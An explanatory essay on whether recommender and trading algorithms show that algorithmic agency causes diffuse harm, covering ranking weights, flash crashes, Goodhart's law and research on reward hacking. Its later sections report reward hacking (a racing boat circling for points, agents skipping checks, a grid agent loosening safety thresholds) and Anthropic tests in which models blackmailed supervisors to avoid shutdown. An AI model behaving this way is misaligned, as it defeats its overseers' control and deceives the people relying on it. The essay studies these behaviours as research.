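# Recommender and Trading Algorithms as Evidence that Agency in Algorithms Causes Harm

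## What do recommender and trading algorithms do, and what harms are attributed to them?

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. A trading algorithm is a program that sends buy and sell orders to a financial market. Companies used both widely long before chatbots became popular. Critics blame recommenders for political hostility, the spread of false news and poor mental health, and trading algorithms for sudden price collapses.

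Some researchers who study the risks of AI treat older systems, such as recommender and trading algorithms, as early evidence that the more an algorithm pursues goals by itself, the more widespread and hard to trace its harms are. They call this property agency, which is a matter of degree and does not imply consciousness or moral responsibility. But other explanations fit many of the same events. A company may have given its system the wrong goal, or failed to watch it closely enough to intervene. Judging between these explanations requires knowing roughly how the systems work.

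### How an engagement ranker works

A company running a platform may want advertising revenue or satisfied users who keep coming back, but nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects those goals. Platforms usually choose posts using engagement instead, which includes clicks, comments, shares and watch time. They can record these immediately for each user and post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

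Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers or users want. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase, and engagement is the main objective of almost every social media recommender. A proxy can diverge from what it stands in for. For example, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

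Ranking happens in stages. A fast first step cuts the pool of possible posts to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The model learns these probabilities from past behaviour, chiefly from what people with similar records did with similar posts. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

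score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose a user might like or comment on either of two posts. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so A ranks first. If the comment weight rises to 5, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so B ranks first. The order flips once the comment weight passes 1.5. The people who set the weights determined the order, since the posts and the predictions about the user stayed the same.

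*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X (formerly Twitter), makes the same distinction between the two halves of the formula. Predicting a reaction is a forecasting task, while deciding what the reaction is worth is "a judgment made by the platform". The study lists the weights that Twitter made public in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays an earlier reading of the same file that put a reply at 27 retweets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan points out that Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because they change often, and that it had already updated the public file once.

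Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like") reports that X released a new set of weights on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, though its finer details deserve some caution. Measured in likes, the weight of a reply went from 54 to 27 to 10, but these figures are only loosely comparable because X also replaced the model that supplies the probabilities. Post B would have scored higher than post A under all three sets of weights.

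These weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of people who have already done so. JOPR describes a claim that circulated after the release and misread the weights. It held that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Reports need a large weight to affect the score because they are rare. If a viewer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting a post, the score drops by about 0.047, roughly what a 10 percent chance of a like adds.

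Further rules then adjust the total. In the same release, a second post by one author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75 percent. Other platforms use different formulas. YouTube, for instance, ranks mainly by expected watch time, so a video that people click on but leave after a few seconds scores low.

Engineers choose the weights, but Narayanan thinks they have very little control over the effects. People who write posts learn what gets rewarded and write more of it, and readers respond in turn, so a small change of weight can have consequences that the engineers neither wanted nor foresaw. He also notes that the individual predictions are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little above 5 percent. (The probabilities in the example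 above are higher than is realistic.) Over a large population, the same predictions are accurate enough to find what will spread, and he thinks this makes the systems powerful and sometimes dangerous. Twitter said its ranking pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day, which is too often for a person to approve each result.

### How trading algorithms work

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A small one, for a single company's shares, might look like this:

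| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | | 500 |
| $10.03 | | 300 |
| $10.02 | | 200 |
| $10.00 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | 300 | |
| $9.95 | 500 | |
| $9.50 | 1,000 | |

Someone who wants to sell 200 shares immediately gets $10.00 for each. Someone who wants to sell 800 immediately has to go further down the list: 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95. The seller collects $7,982, and the last trade takes place at $9.95.

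Now suppose the buyers at $9.99 and $9.95 had cancelled their offers a moment before. The first 200 shares still sell for $10.00, but the other 600 sell for $9.50. The seller collects $7,700, and the price drops 5 percent. The order is the same size, but the market has less liquidity, the capacity to absorb an order without a large change in price.

Large investors use execution algorithms to avoid pushing the price against themselves in this way. These algorithms split a large order into small ones and send them to the market over time. A pension fund with 80,000 shares to sell might have a program send out 400 orders of 200 shares each, leaving time for new buyers to arrive. The fund or its broker picks the rule that sets the pace. The rule may be to sell equal amounts every minute or a fixed percentage of the volume others are trading. It may also set a price below which the program must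 stop.

The other party to many of these trades is a high-frequency trader, a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Some of these firms act as market makers, which offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. In the book above, a firm that buys 200 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 makes $4. If the price falls to $9.50 before it can sell, it loses $100, the profit on 25 successful rounds. A prudent market maker therefore has its programs cancel their offers quickly when prices start to jump. Canceling is sensible for each firm, but it can remove liquidity just when a large seller needs it.

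A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices followed by a quick recovery. The best known happened in US markets on 6 May 2010. A flash crash can start with a human error rather than a faulty program. On 2 May 2022 the main Swedish share index fell 6.8 percent in about five minutes, and Citigroup later admitted that one of its traders in London had made a mistake entering a transaction.

### What harms critics allege

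A harm is diffuse when it does a little damage to each of many people, so that no single action or victim stands out. If a pricing program added $5 a month to a million rents, tenants would lose $60 million a year, but few of them would have reason to complain. A systemic harm arises in or spreads through a whole system, such as a market or a society. A delayed harm appears some time after its cause. A harm can fit one or more of these categories. A flash crash is systemic but over in minutes, while a slow rise in rents may be diffuse, systemic and delayed.

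*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) bases its case about agency largely on delayed harms and systemic harms, meaning those embedded throughout society. It warns that a system can do lasting damage in aggregate even when each of its decisions has low stakes, and that such damage is harder to analyse than an immediate injury.

The charge against recommenders that has been tested most in experiments is that they increase polarization, particularly affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political party and towards the opposing one. Earlier research reviewed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that sensational posts and posts hostile to the other side attract more engagement, so a ranker that sorts by predicted engagement would show more of them. It would also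 show more false news if invented stories draw more comments than accurate ones. A third allegation is that social media use contributes to poor mental health. Chan and colleagues describe the link between social media and these harms as speculation, cite evidence on both sides for many of them, and call for caution because the platforms are so large.

Algorithms in markets are blamed for sudden crashes and higher prices. The crashes are attributed to the trading programs described above, and the higher prices to programs that set prices for shares or for ordinary goods and services. For example, Chan and colleagues cite recent evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

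Narayanan would divide the list differently. He counts damage to mental health as a harm to individuals, however many people it affects, and reserves "harm to society" for harms that are more than the sum of individual injuries. His main example is the effect on institutions. Journalism and science each have their own standards of quality, but a feed that ranks by engagement rewards work on other grounds.

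### What can be measured, and what must be inferred

A trading loss is the easiest of these harms to measure. Exchanges record the price, size and time of each trade, so the seller in the example can see that the cancelled offers cost $282. The records don't establish whether to blame the cancelled offers or the decision to sell 800 shares at once, and whoever bought at $9.50 has gained if the price recovers. Harm from higher prices is harder to measure. Anyone can look up a rent, but an overcharge is the difference between that rent and the one a landlord would have asked without the algorithm, which nobody observed.

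Researchers have to infer changes in attitudes, often from a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. An election campaign or a family quarrel could also change that gap, so to measure the effect of a feed, researchers have to assign different feeds to people at random and compare the averages. Stray and colleagues did this with 9,386 people over six months and found an average difference in the gap of about 1.5 degrees, which is too small for any individual participant to have noticed. A platform can directly count how often people saw or shared a false news story, but finding out what they came to believe takes a survey.

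Random assignment can also miss systemic harm. A company that tests a new ranking rule on some of its users assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Narayanan argues that if the rule damages an election or a newspaper, it also harms the comparison group and people who never open the app. The two groups might then look alike however large the harm was, so a null result is weaker evidence against harm to society than against harm to individual users.

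### Three candidate explanations

If some of these harms are real and the algorithms contributed to them, the cause could be agency, a badly chosen objective, or weak oversight. Agency would be the cause if the damage came from the system's freedom to find its own means to a measurable goal, act without a person approving each step, and perhaps plan ahead. The objective would be the cause if the system pursued the objective its designers gave it, but they had chosen the wrong one. Weak oversight would be the cause if the limits, checks, monitoring and rules that should have let people detect and stop an error were missing or failed.

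The explanations are hard to keep apart when applied to a single case. If post B in the earlier example were an insult aimed at the other party, a critic of the objective would point to the weight of 5 on comments. A critic of the oversight would ask why nobody at the company looked at what was rising to the top of the feed. Someone who suspects agency could reply that no engineer ever told the system to promote insults, and that it came to do so on its own by learning which posts people answer.

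## How do accounts of AI agency use these systems as evidence?

Chan and colleagues made the fullest case for the agency explanation in 2023. They wanted to anticipate the harms of systems that companies had only begun to deploy, and to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Their older examples are recommenders and a program that sets rents. Other researchers have since added the Flash Crash. Together, these researchers use feeds and trading programs as evidence about AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

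### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics, and the more of them a system shows, especially in combination, the more agency they ascribe to it:

- Underspecification: people give the system a goal but do not tell it how to reach that goal.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human approving each one.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective.
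- Long-term planning: it chooses actions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

The list doesn't include a way to weigh its four characteristics against each other, so it can clearly rank two systems only when one matches or exceeds the other on all four.

A literature review illustrates what it means for a system to be more agentic. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest. Nobody tells it which queries to run (underspecification), and nobody approves its choice of papers (directness of impact). The user also loses the chance to notice halfway through that it has picked the wrong papers.

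A system can run unattended without being agentic. Chan and colleagues deny agency to many factory robots that run unattended, because the robots' actions affect only the product they make. An execution algorithm also runs unattended, but its orders move the price at which everyone else trades, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

They also distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs. A trading loss traced to faulty code, however large, would therefore not support their thesis, which concerns harms that can occur even when a system works correctly.

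Two of the four characteristics overlap with the rival explanations. If no human approves a system's actions, its impact is more direct, but its owners also oversee it less. A goal-directed system has a measurable objective, which can be the wrong one. Chan and colleagues describe a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase total reward over time. The programmers rewarded it for its score, and it left the track and kept circling to collect points without finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The score was a bad proxy for racing well, but a boat with a scripted route round the track would have finished the race under the same scoring rule, so the failure required both a bad objective and the freedom to look for ways of meeting it.

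### Why harm might grow with agency

Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to cause more harm for several reasons. People will hand over more important work to systems that seem able to manage it alone. Designers find it hard to specify the right objective, and even a system trained on the right one may behave quite differently in a new environment. Reward hacking can increase abruptly with a model's size or training time, because a more capable model is better at finding unforeseen ways to score highly. If a system plans ahead, examining one of its decisions may not reveal the reason for the whole series.

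These are reasons to worry about future systems. The claims about existing ones are much more cautious. Chan and colleagues treat the harms of social media as speculative and acknowledge that many of these harms involve no algorithm trained to act over long time horizons. Much of the evidence about recommenders thus concerns systems that score low on long-term planning, one of the four characteristics.

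Chan and colleagues are more worried about recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which have an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs if doing so raises the metric they optimize. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders of this type by 2023. However, the incentive doesn't show that these recommenders actually change users' preferences or beliefs, and Chan and colleagues consider the practical problem of measuring such effects on live platforms unsolved.

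Another difficulty comes from their comparison with automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions without human intervention in places such as hospitals and courts. They accept that such systems can do similar diffuse and long-term harm, although many of them have less freedom to choose their own means. If so, diffuse harm alone is not evidence of agency. In 2023 they still treated the causal link as something to investigate, and asked researchers to develop metrics for agency partly to study when it causes harm and when it is merely correlated with harm.

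The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already used recommenders as a leading example in *Human Compatible* (2019). He describes algorithms that aren't very intelligent but select content for billions of people, and argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. But he mainly criticizes the practice of building machines to pursue a fixed objective that their designers have written down. He uses the example to warn about objectives at least as much as about agency, and he expects a wrong objective to become more dangerous as machines get better at achieving it.

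### How the Flash Crash entered the argument

Chan and colleagues do not discuss trading in their main text and mention finance only in passing, for instance as a field where reward hacking could do great damage. A year later, an overlapping group combined the four characteristics into one definition in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, a system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting on the world itself, without people intervening or specifying the method. They also warn that AI agents could enter destabilising feedback loops with one another, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 crash.

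A feedback loop occurs when a system's output becomes part of its own input. The order book in the previous section contained offers to buy 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99, 500 at $9.95 and 1,000 at $9.50. Suppose an investor sells 500 shares, and the last trade is at $9.99. Two other firms have programs that sell 500 shares whenever the price falls. The first program's sale takes the price to $9.95, and the second's takes it to $9.50. If no new buyers arrive in between, the price has fallen 5 percent without any news about the company, although each program sold early as its owner intended.

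Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the 2010 flash crash as their main example of a feedback loop. They think its speed sets it apart from other loops, such as those behind wars and ecological disasters. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then have little time to react when something goes wrong. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues concede that more recent studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash, although these algorithms are widely thought to have contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances. That contribution can still matter, but it is a weaker claim than a reader might infer from the phrase "feedback loop".

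Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) pair trading algorithms with recommenders most closely, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write safety rules for AI. They borrow from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed to explain disasters in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. According to the theory, interactions between the parts may cause a disaster even if no single part's failure accounts for it. Gipiškis and colleagues give the Flash Crash as one example, saying that interactions between trading algorithms "partly" caused it although each algorithm was working as intended. Their other example is an increasingly polarized society, which they say is "potentially" the result of recommenders that simply recommended what users were likely to engage with.

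The two cases differ in that a crash of this kind needs many programs that react to each other, while one company's recommender could in principle polarize its users without interacting with another algorithm. "Working as intended" rules out a bug but is consistent with blaming the objective, since a feed that successfully maximises the wrong quantity is also working as intended. Gipiškis and colleagues discuss an AI system's degree of autonomy under a separate heading, so their account of the two cases doesn't depend on it.

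Others had drawn similar lessons from the crash without relying on agency. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) attributes it to interactions between programs that different firms managed independently, which created conditions that no owner or developer had foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014) to show that simple programs can have complicated effects when they interact, and that a program keeps following an instruction after its underlying assumption stops being true. He also pointed out that automation helped end the crash, because an automatic rule paused trading faster than any human supervisor could have. Bostrom's book is about machines far more intelligent than people, but his lessons from the crash concern interaction and safeguards.

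Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control, because the market collapsed in minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. He accepts that nobody lost their life or their autonomy in the crash, but argues that a slow build-up of dependence can end in a sudden failure. That might be true even if none of the programs had much agency.

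Several of the works that cite the crash share authors, so their number overstates the independent support. Alan Chan, the lead author of the 2023 and 2024 papers, is also the second author of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. That report's lead author, Lewis Hammond, helped write the 2024 paper. Chin co-wrote the catalogue that pairs the crash with polarizing feeds. These works apply the crash to new questions, and none of them newly investigates what happened in the market.

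### The argument in premises

These works supply the parts of an argument from older systems to newer ones, which can be put like this:

1. Recommenders and trading algorithms have some agency.
2. They have done diffuse or systemic harm.
3. Their agency produced that harm.
4. Newer AI systems have more agency.

So newer AI systems will probably do more harm of this kind.

Premise 1 is easy to accept if agency is a matter of degree, although a program that sells a fixed number of shares every minute has very little of it. The evidence for premise 2 is uneven. The Flash Crash undoubtedly happened, but the social harms of recommenders are much less certain. Chan and colleagues support premise 4 with economic reasoning. They argue that a more agentic system saves its owner the cost of human intervention and may find better solutions because it can search among more of them. Their example is AlphaGo,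 which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that confused people at the time.

Premise 3 is the disputed one. If a system had some agency and then did harm, that does not show that the agency caused the harm. A wrong objective, weak oversight, or the interaction of simple parts might explain it as well or better. Financial panics also predate trading programs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, says markets have a century of experience with cascades, in which one failure or sale sets off the next.

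The conclusion also requires that greater agency lead to more harm, at least when other things stay the same, which is a stronger claim than that agency contributed. If the harm arises only when a system has both a bad objective and the freedom to pursue it, as in the boat race, then agency is a cause, but designers who chose better objectives could build more agentic systems and still see less harm. The forecast would then depend on whether objectives and oversight improve as quickly as agency grows.

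Someone who rejects premise 3 can still make a weaker argument. The older cases would still illustrate that a system can do widespread damage while each of its parts works, and that people may not notice until the damage adds up. That is a reason to watch newer systems closely, but not a reason to predict that harm will rise with agency. Much of what Chan and colleagues recommend, such as testing systems in simulations before release, depends only on the weaker argument. They add that finding no harm in such a test should not count as proof of safety.

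### Does talk of agency hide human choices?

Another objection is to the word "agency" itself. If commentators write that an algorithm divided a country or crashed a market, readers may forget that people at a company chose its objective, decided to release it and earned money from it. Chan and colleagues quote Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who wrote in 2017 that the humans who design computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave. Johnson and Verdicchio also coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. Other critics call AI agency a myth that hides the power of companies and the labour of the often exploited workers who make the systems possible.

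Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate. The law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee acted on their own. Similarly, a company can be responsible for a system whose individual actions it didn't choose. They want accountability to reach beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company culture that push developers to release systems quickly. They also cite a survey in which people who read about fictional AI robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible. This is mild evidence against the fear that talk of agency helps companies avoid responsibility, though the result may not apply to real products from companies with legal departments.

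These accounts respond that people who assume no algorithm can have agency won't recognise when they are giving up their own. Describing an algorithm as a set of instructions is accurate for many purposes, but it leaves out how a learning system responds to its surroundings and produces results that nobody foresaw. For example, engineers set engagement weights by hand, yet Narayanan found that they have little control over the weights' effects.

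The reply is convincing about blame, because a company remains responsible whether or not its recommender has agency. It is less convincing about causes. In the earlier example, raising the weight on comments from 1 to 5 moved post B above post A without changing the system's agency. If choices like that account for most of the harm, a critic can accept Chan and colleagues' account of agency and still say that agency explains little of the harm.

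### From trading programs to AI agents

The older systems also differ from the AI agents they are used as evidence about. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines modern multi-agent systems partly by their agents' ability to reason flexibly and their frequent use of free-form language to communicate. Traditional distributed systems, by contrast, communicate through rigidly defined protocols. Programs that follow fixed rules and interact only through buy and sell orders, like those in the order-book example, belong with the traditional systems.

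If programs with almost no agency could take part in the 2010 Flash Crash, the crash is weak evidence that agency makes crashes more likely. More flexible systems might well find more ways to exploit or destabilise a market. To support the claim about agency, though, researchers would need to compare the Flash Crash with what more agentic programs do in similar conditions. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which lets the programs of 2010 count as slightly agentic but doesn't provide that comparison.

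*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* comes closer to testing agency. It reports that trading agents built on language models can deepen a crash the size of the one in 2010, even without an attacker, if the underlying model sells when prices fall. The cause is still uncertain, because in the order-book example above, two programs without language models also deepened the fall by following a fixed rule to sell when prices fell. A test of agency would have to compare fixed-rule programs and language-model agents with the same tendency to sell.

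The analogy has also reached a wider public. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column from November 2025, imagines a minor bug at an internet provider in July 2028. AI agents at cloud companies mistake the resulting traffic for an attack and lock out new customers, agents at power utilities respond to a surge in demand with blackouts, and investors' trading agents throw the markets into chaos. The column compares this cascade to a flash crash that spreads through all networked systems, even though every agent does exactly what it is meant to do. The scenario is openly fictional, so it makes the mechanism easy to picture but adds no evidence that it is likely.

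Researchers can now test directly whether an AI system may turn to a harmful means of reaching its goal, so they no longer need to argue from a trading program of 2010. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe tests reported in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When models such as Claude Opus faced a simulated threat of shutdown, they wrote blackmail messages to their human supervisors, threatening to harm their reputations unless the shutdown was called off. The cause is still open to dispute, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues allow that such a model may be trying to preserve itself or may simply be pursuing its main objective. The experiments also took place under controlled conditions, and each threat was aimed at a particular person, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up slowly across millions of people. Recommenders are still useful for studying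 that kind of harm because a large public has used them for years and experiments have given thousands of people different feeds, neither of which is yet true of newer agents.

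## What would show that agency, and not the objective or the oversight, caused a harm?

A researcher can tell the three explanations apart by changing one factor, holding the other two fixed, and seeing whether the harm changes. Suppose post B from the first section is an insult that reaches the top of the feed because people reply to it, and the researcher can rebuild the platform at will.

If agency causes the insults, they should become rarer when engineers replace the learning system with a simpler program, such as one that sorts posts by how many comments they already have, and change nothing else. If the objective causes them, they should become rarer when engineers lower the weight on comments but keep the learning system. If weak oversight causes them, they should become rarer when the company keeps the system and its weights but hires reviewers who can remove posts from the top of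 the feed.

More than one factor can pass this test. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and they include inadequate safeguards among these sources. Oversight nearly always passes, because good enough checks would stop nearly any harm, whatever its cause. We therefore learn little about whether agency contributed to a harm by finding that better checks would have prevented it.

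### A worked example

The table gives fictional harm scores for four versions of one system, all under the same oversight.

| | Good objective | Bad objective |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 0 | 2 |
| High agency | 1 | 10 |

Agency adds 1 unit of harm under the good objective and 8 under the bad one. If the two effects were additive, a system with high agency and a bad objective would score 1 + 2 = 3. It scores 10, so 7 units appear only when both factors are present. Removing either factor removes all 7, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

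An investigator who compares only the two systems with a bad objective will attribute 8 of the 10 units of harm to agency, while one who compares only the two systems with high agency will attribute 9 to the objective. Both measurements are correct, but they add up to 17 because each includes the same 7 units. Splitting those 7 evenly would give agency 4.5 and the objective 5.5, but the even split is an accounting convention that no experiment could confirm.

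This is a minor problem for someone deciding what to repair. A better objective reduces the harm from 10 to 1, less agency reduces it to 2, and the choice depends on what each repair costs. The problem is bigger for a forecaster, because anyone who learned the effect of agency from systems with bad objectives would expect a more agentic system to add 8 units of harm, when a well-designed one would add only 1.

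Real cases rarely fill in the whole table. An accident inquiry observes one of the four combinations of agency and objective and has to infer what would have happened under the other three. If oversight also varies, there are eight combinations.

### Why the combination should matter: Goodhart's law

In his 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the observation and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of comments on a post may be a fair guide to its quality until a ranker starts searching millions of posts for those that draw the most.

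*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together only because something else produces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.
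- Extremal: optimisation pushes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.
- Adversarial: someone games the proxy. This may be an outsider, such as a writer who baits people into replying, or the AI system itself.

A regressional or causal failure requires almost no agency, since even a coach who picks players with a tape measure can choose the wrong team. These failures correspond to the 2 in the table. Extremal failures become more likely the further a system can search, and a system has to be fairly capable before it can game its own proxy. These last two mechanisms would produce the 7 units that belong to the combination.

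El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If the gap is very large for a few posts, such as insults that draw thousands of angry replies, those posts fill the top of the ranking. Optimising harder can then make the feed worse, which they call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, optimising harder does not improve the feed.

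### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that leave out something people value. In their model a person sets an objective and a machine changes the world to increase it. They assume that:

- the person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each;
- resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another;
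- the objective mentions only some of the attributes;
- the machine keeps going until the objective is as high as it can be, or rises without limit;
- the person never changes the objective or switches the machine off.

Their own example is a recommender whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table applies these rules to made-up values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

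| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage. True value first rises from 16 to 20, then falls below 16 as the recommender removes the last of the diversity and well-being for tiny gains in the other two.

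The theorem generalises this. Whichever attributes the designers include, the true value eventually falls below any given level, provided two conditions hold. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the first condition fails, the result does not hold for some incomplete objective.

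A recommender with the same incomplete objective would have done good if it had stopped at the early stage. The harm occurs only when the objective leaves something out and the machine is persistent enough to exploit the omission. The table of harm scores shows this pattern.

The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" is, so the delay could be short or could outlast the platform. It does not apply to an objective that includes everything people value but weights it badly. It also assumes that people know what they want, reason well and agree with one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the other cases to later work, but people on any large platform disagree. The model also contains only one machine, so it cannot represent a crash that arises from many trading programs interacting.

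Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, making it safe for a very capable system would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, whereas simple or even random behaviour is harmless. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, whereas an incompetent agent would be unlikely to get its code accepted.

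They also prove that some imperfect objectives do more good than an uninformed policy if designers limit the system's capability by the right amount. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They acknowledge this limitation, which matters because people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next.

### What experiments have found

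In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the idea in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty proxies for the true objectives, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and scored the agents on the true objectives. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. In some simulations they also varied the training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

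In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car made no progress.

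True reward fell for five of the nine proxies as agents became more capable, in four cases abruptly. It did not fall for the other four. In the Atari game, for example, agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, and those with larger networks also earned more points because they flew the plane better.

Pan and colleagues trained every agent on a faulty proxy, so their results apply only to the bad-objective column of the table. They also varied capability rather than agency. The small network had as much freedom on the highway as the large one, and nobody approved either network's moves. The experiment does show that the harm from a bad objective can depend heavily on what the system is able to do.

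Later work has not shown that more capable systems generally exploit a bad objective more. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write software that the agents could check against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. They treated the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although never zero. Part of this trend could reflect skill, because a weak model may fail the hidden tests simply by writing poor software. The gap also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 among those over 25,000 lines.

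*EvilGenie* (2025) also reports less reward hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but finds no significant trend over time across all the models tested. In the simple test worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), however, scaling models up to 14 billion parameters did not eliminate reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale, because models of different sizes usually also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

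Training may matter more than size. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as skipping a required check. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mostly from examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero.

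This comparison comes closer to observing one system at two levels of agency than a comparison of model sizes does. But Thaman calls it observational, since everything about the later training differed. Reinforcement learning also gave R1-Zero a different objective, so the comparison changes both agency and the objective. Another result is evidence against a simple link between capability and taking shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 88.5 percent, and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions it took them in 1.2 percent of runs, and the rate rose for every other model too.

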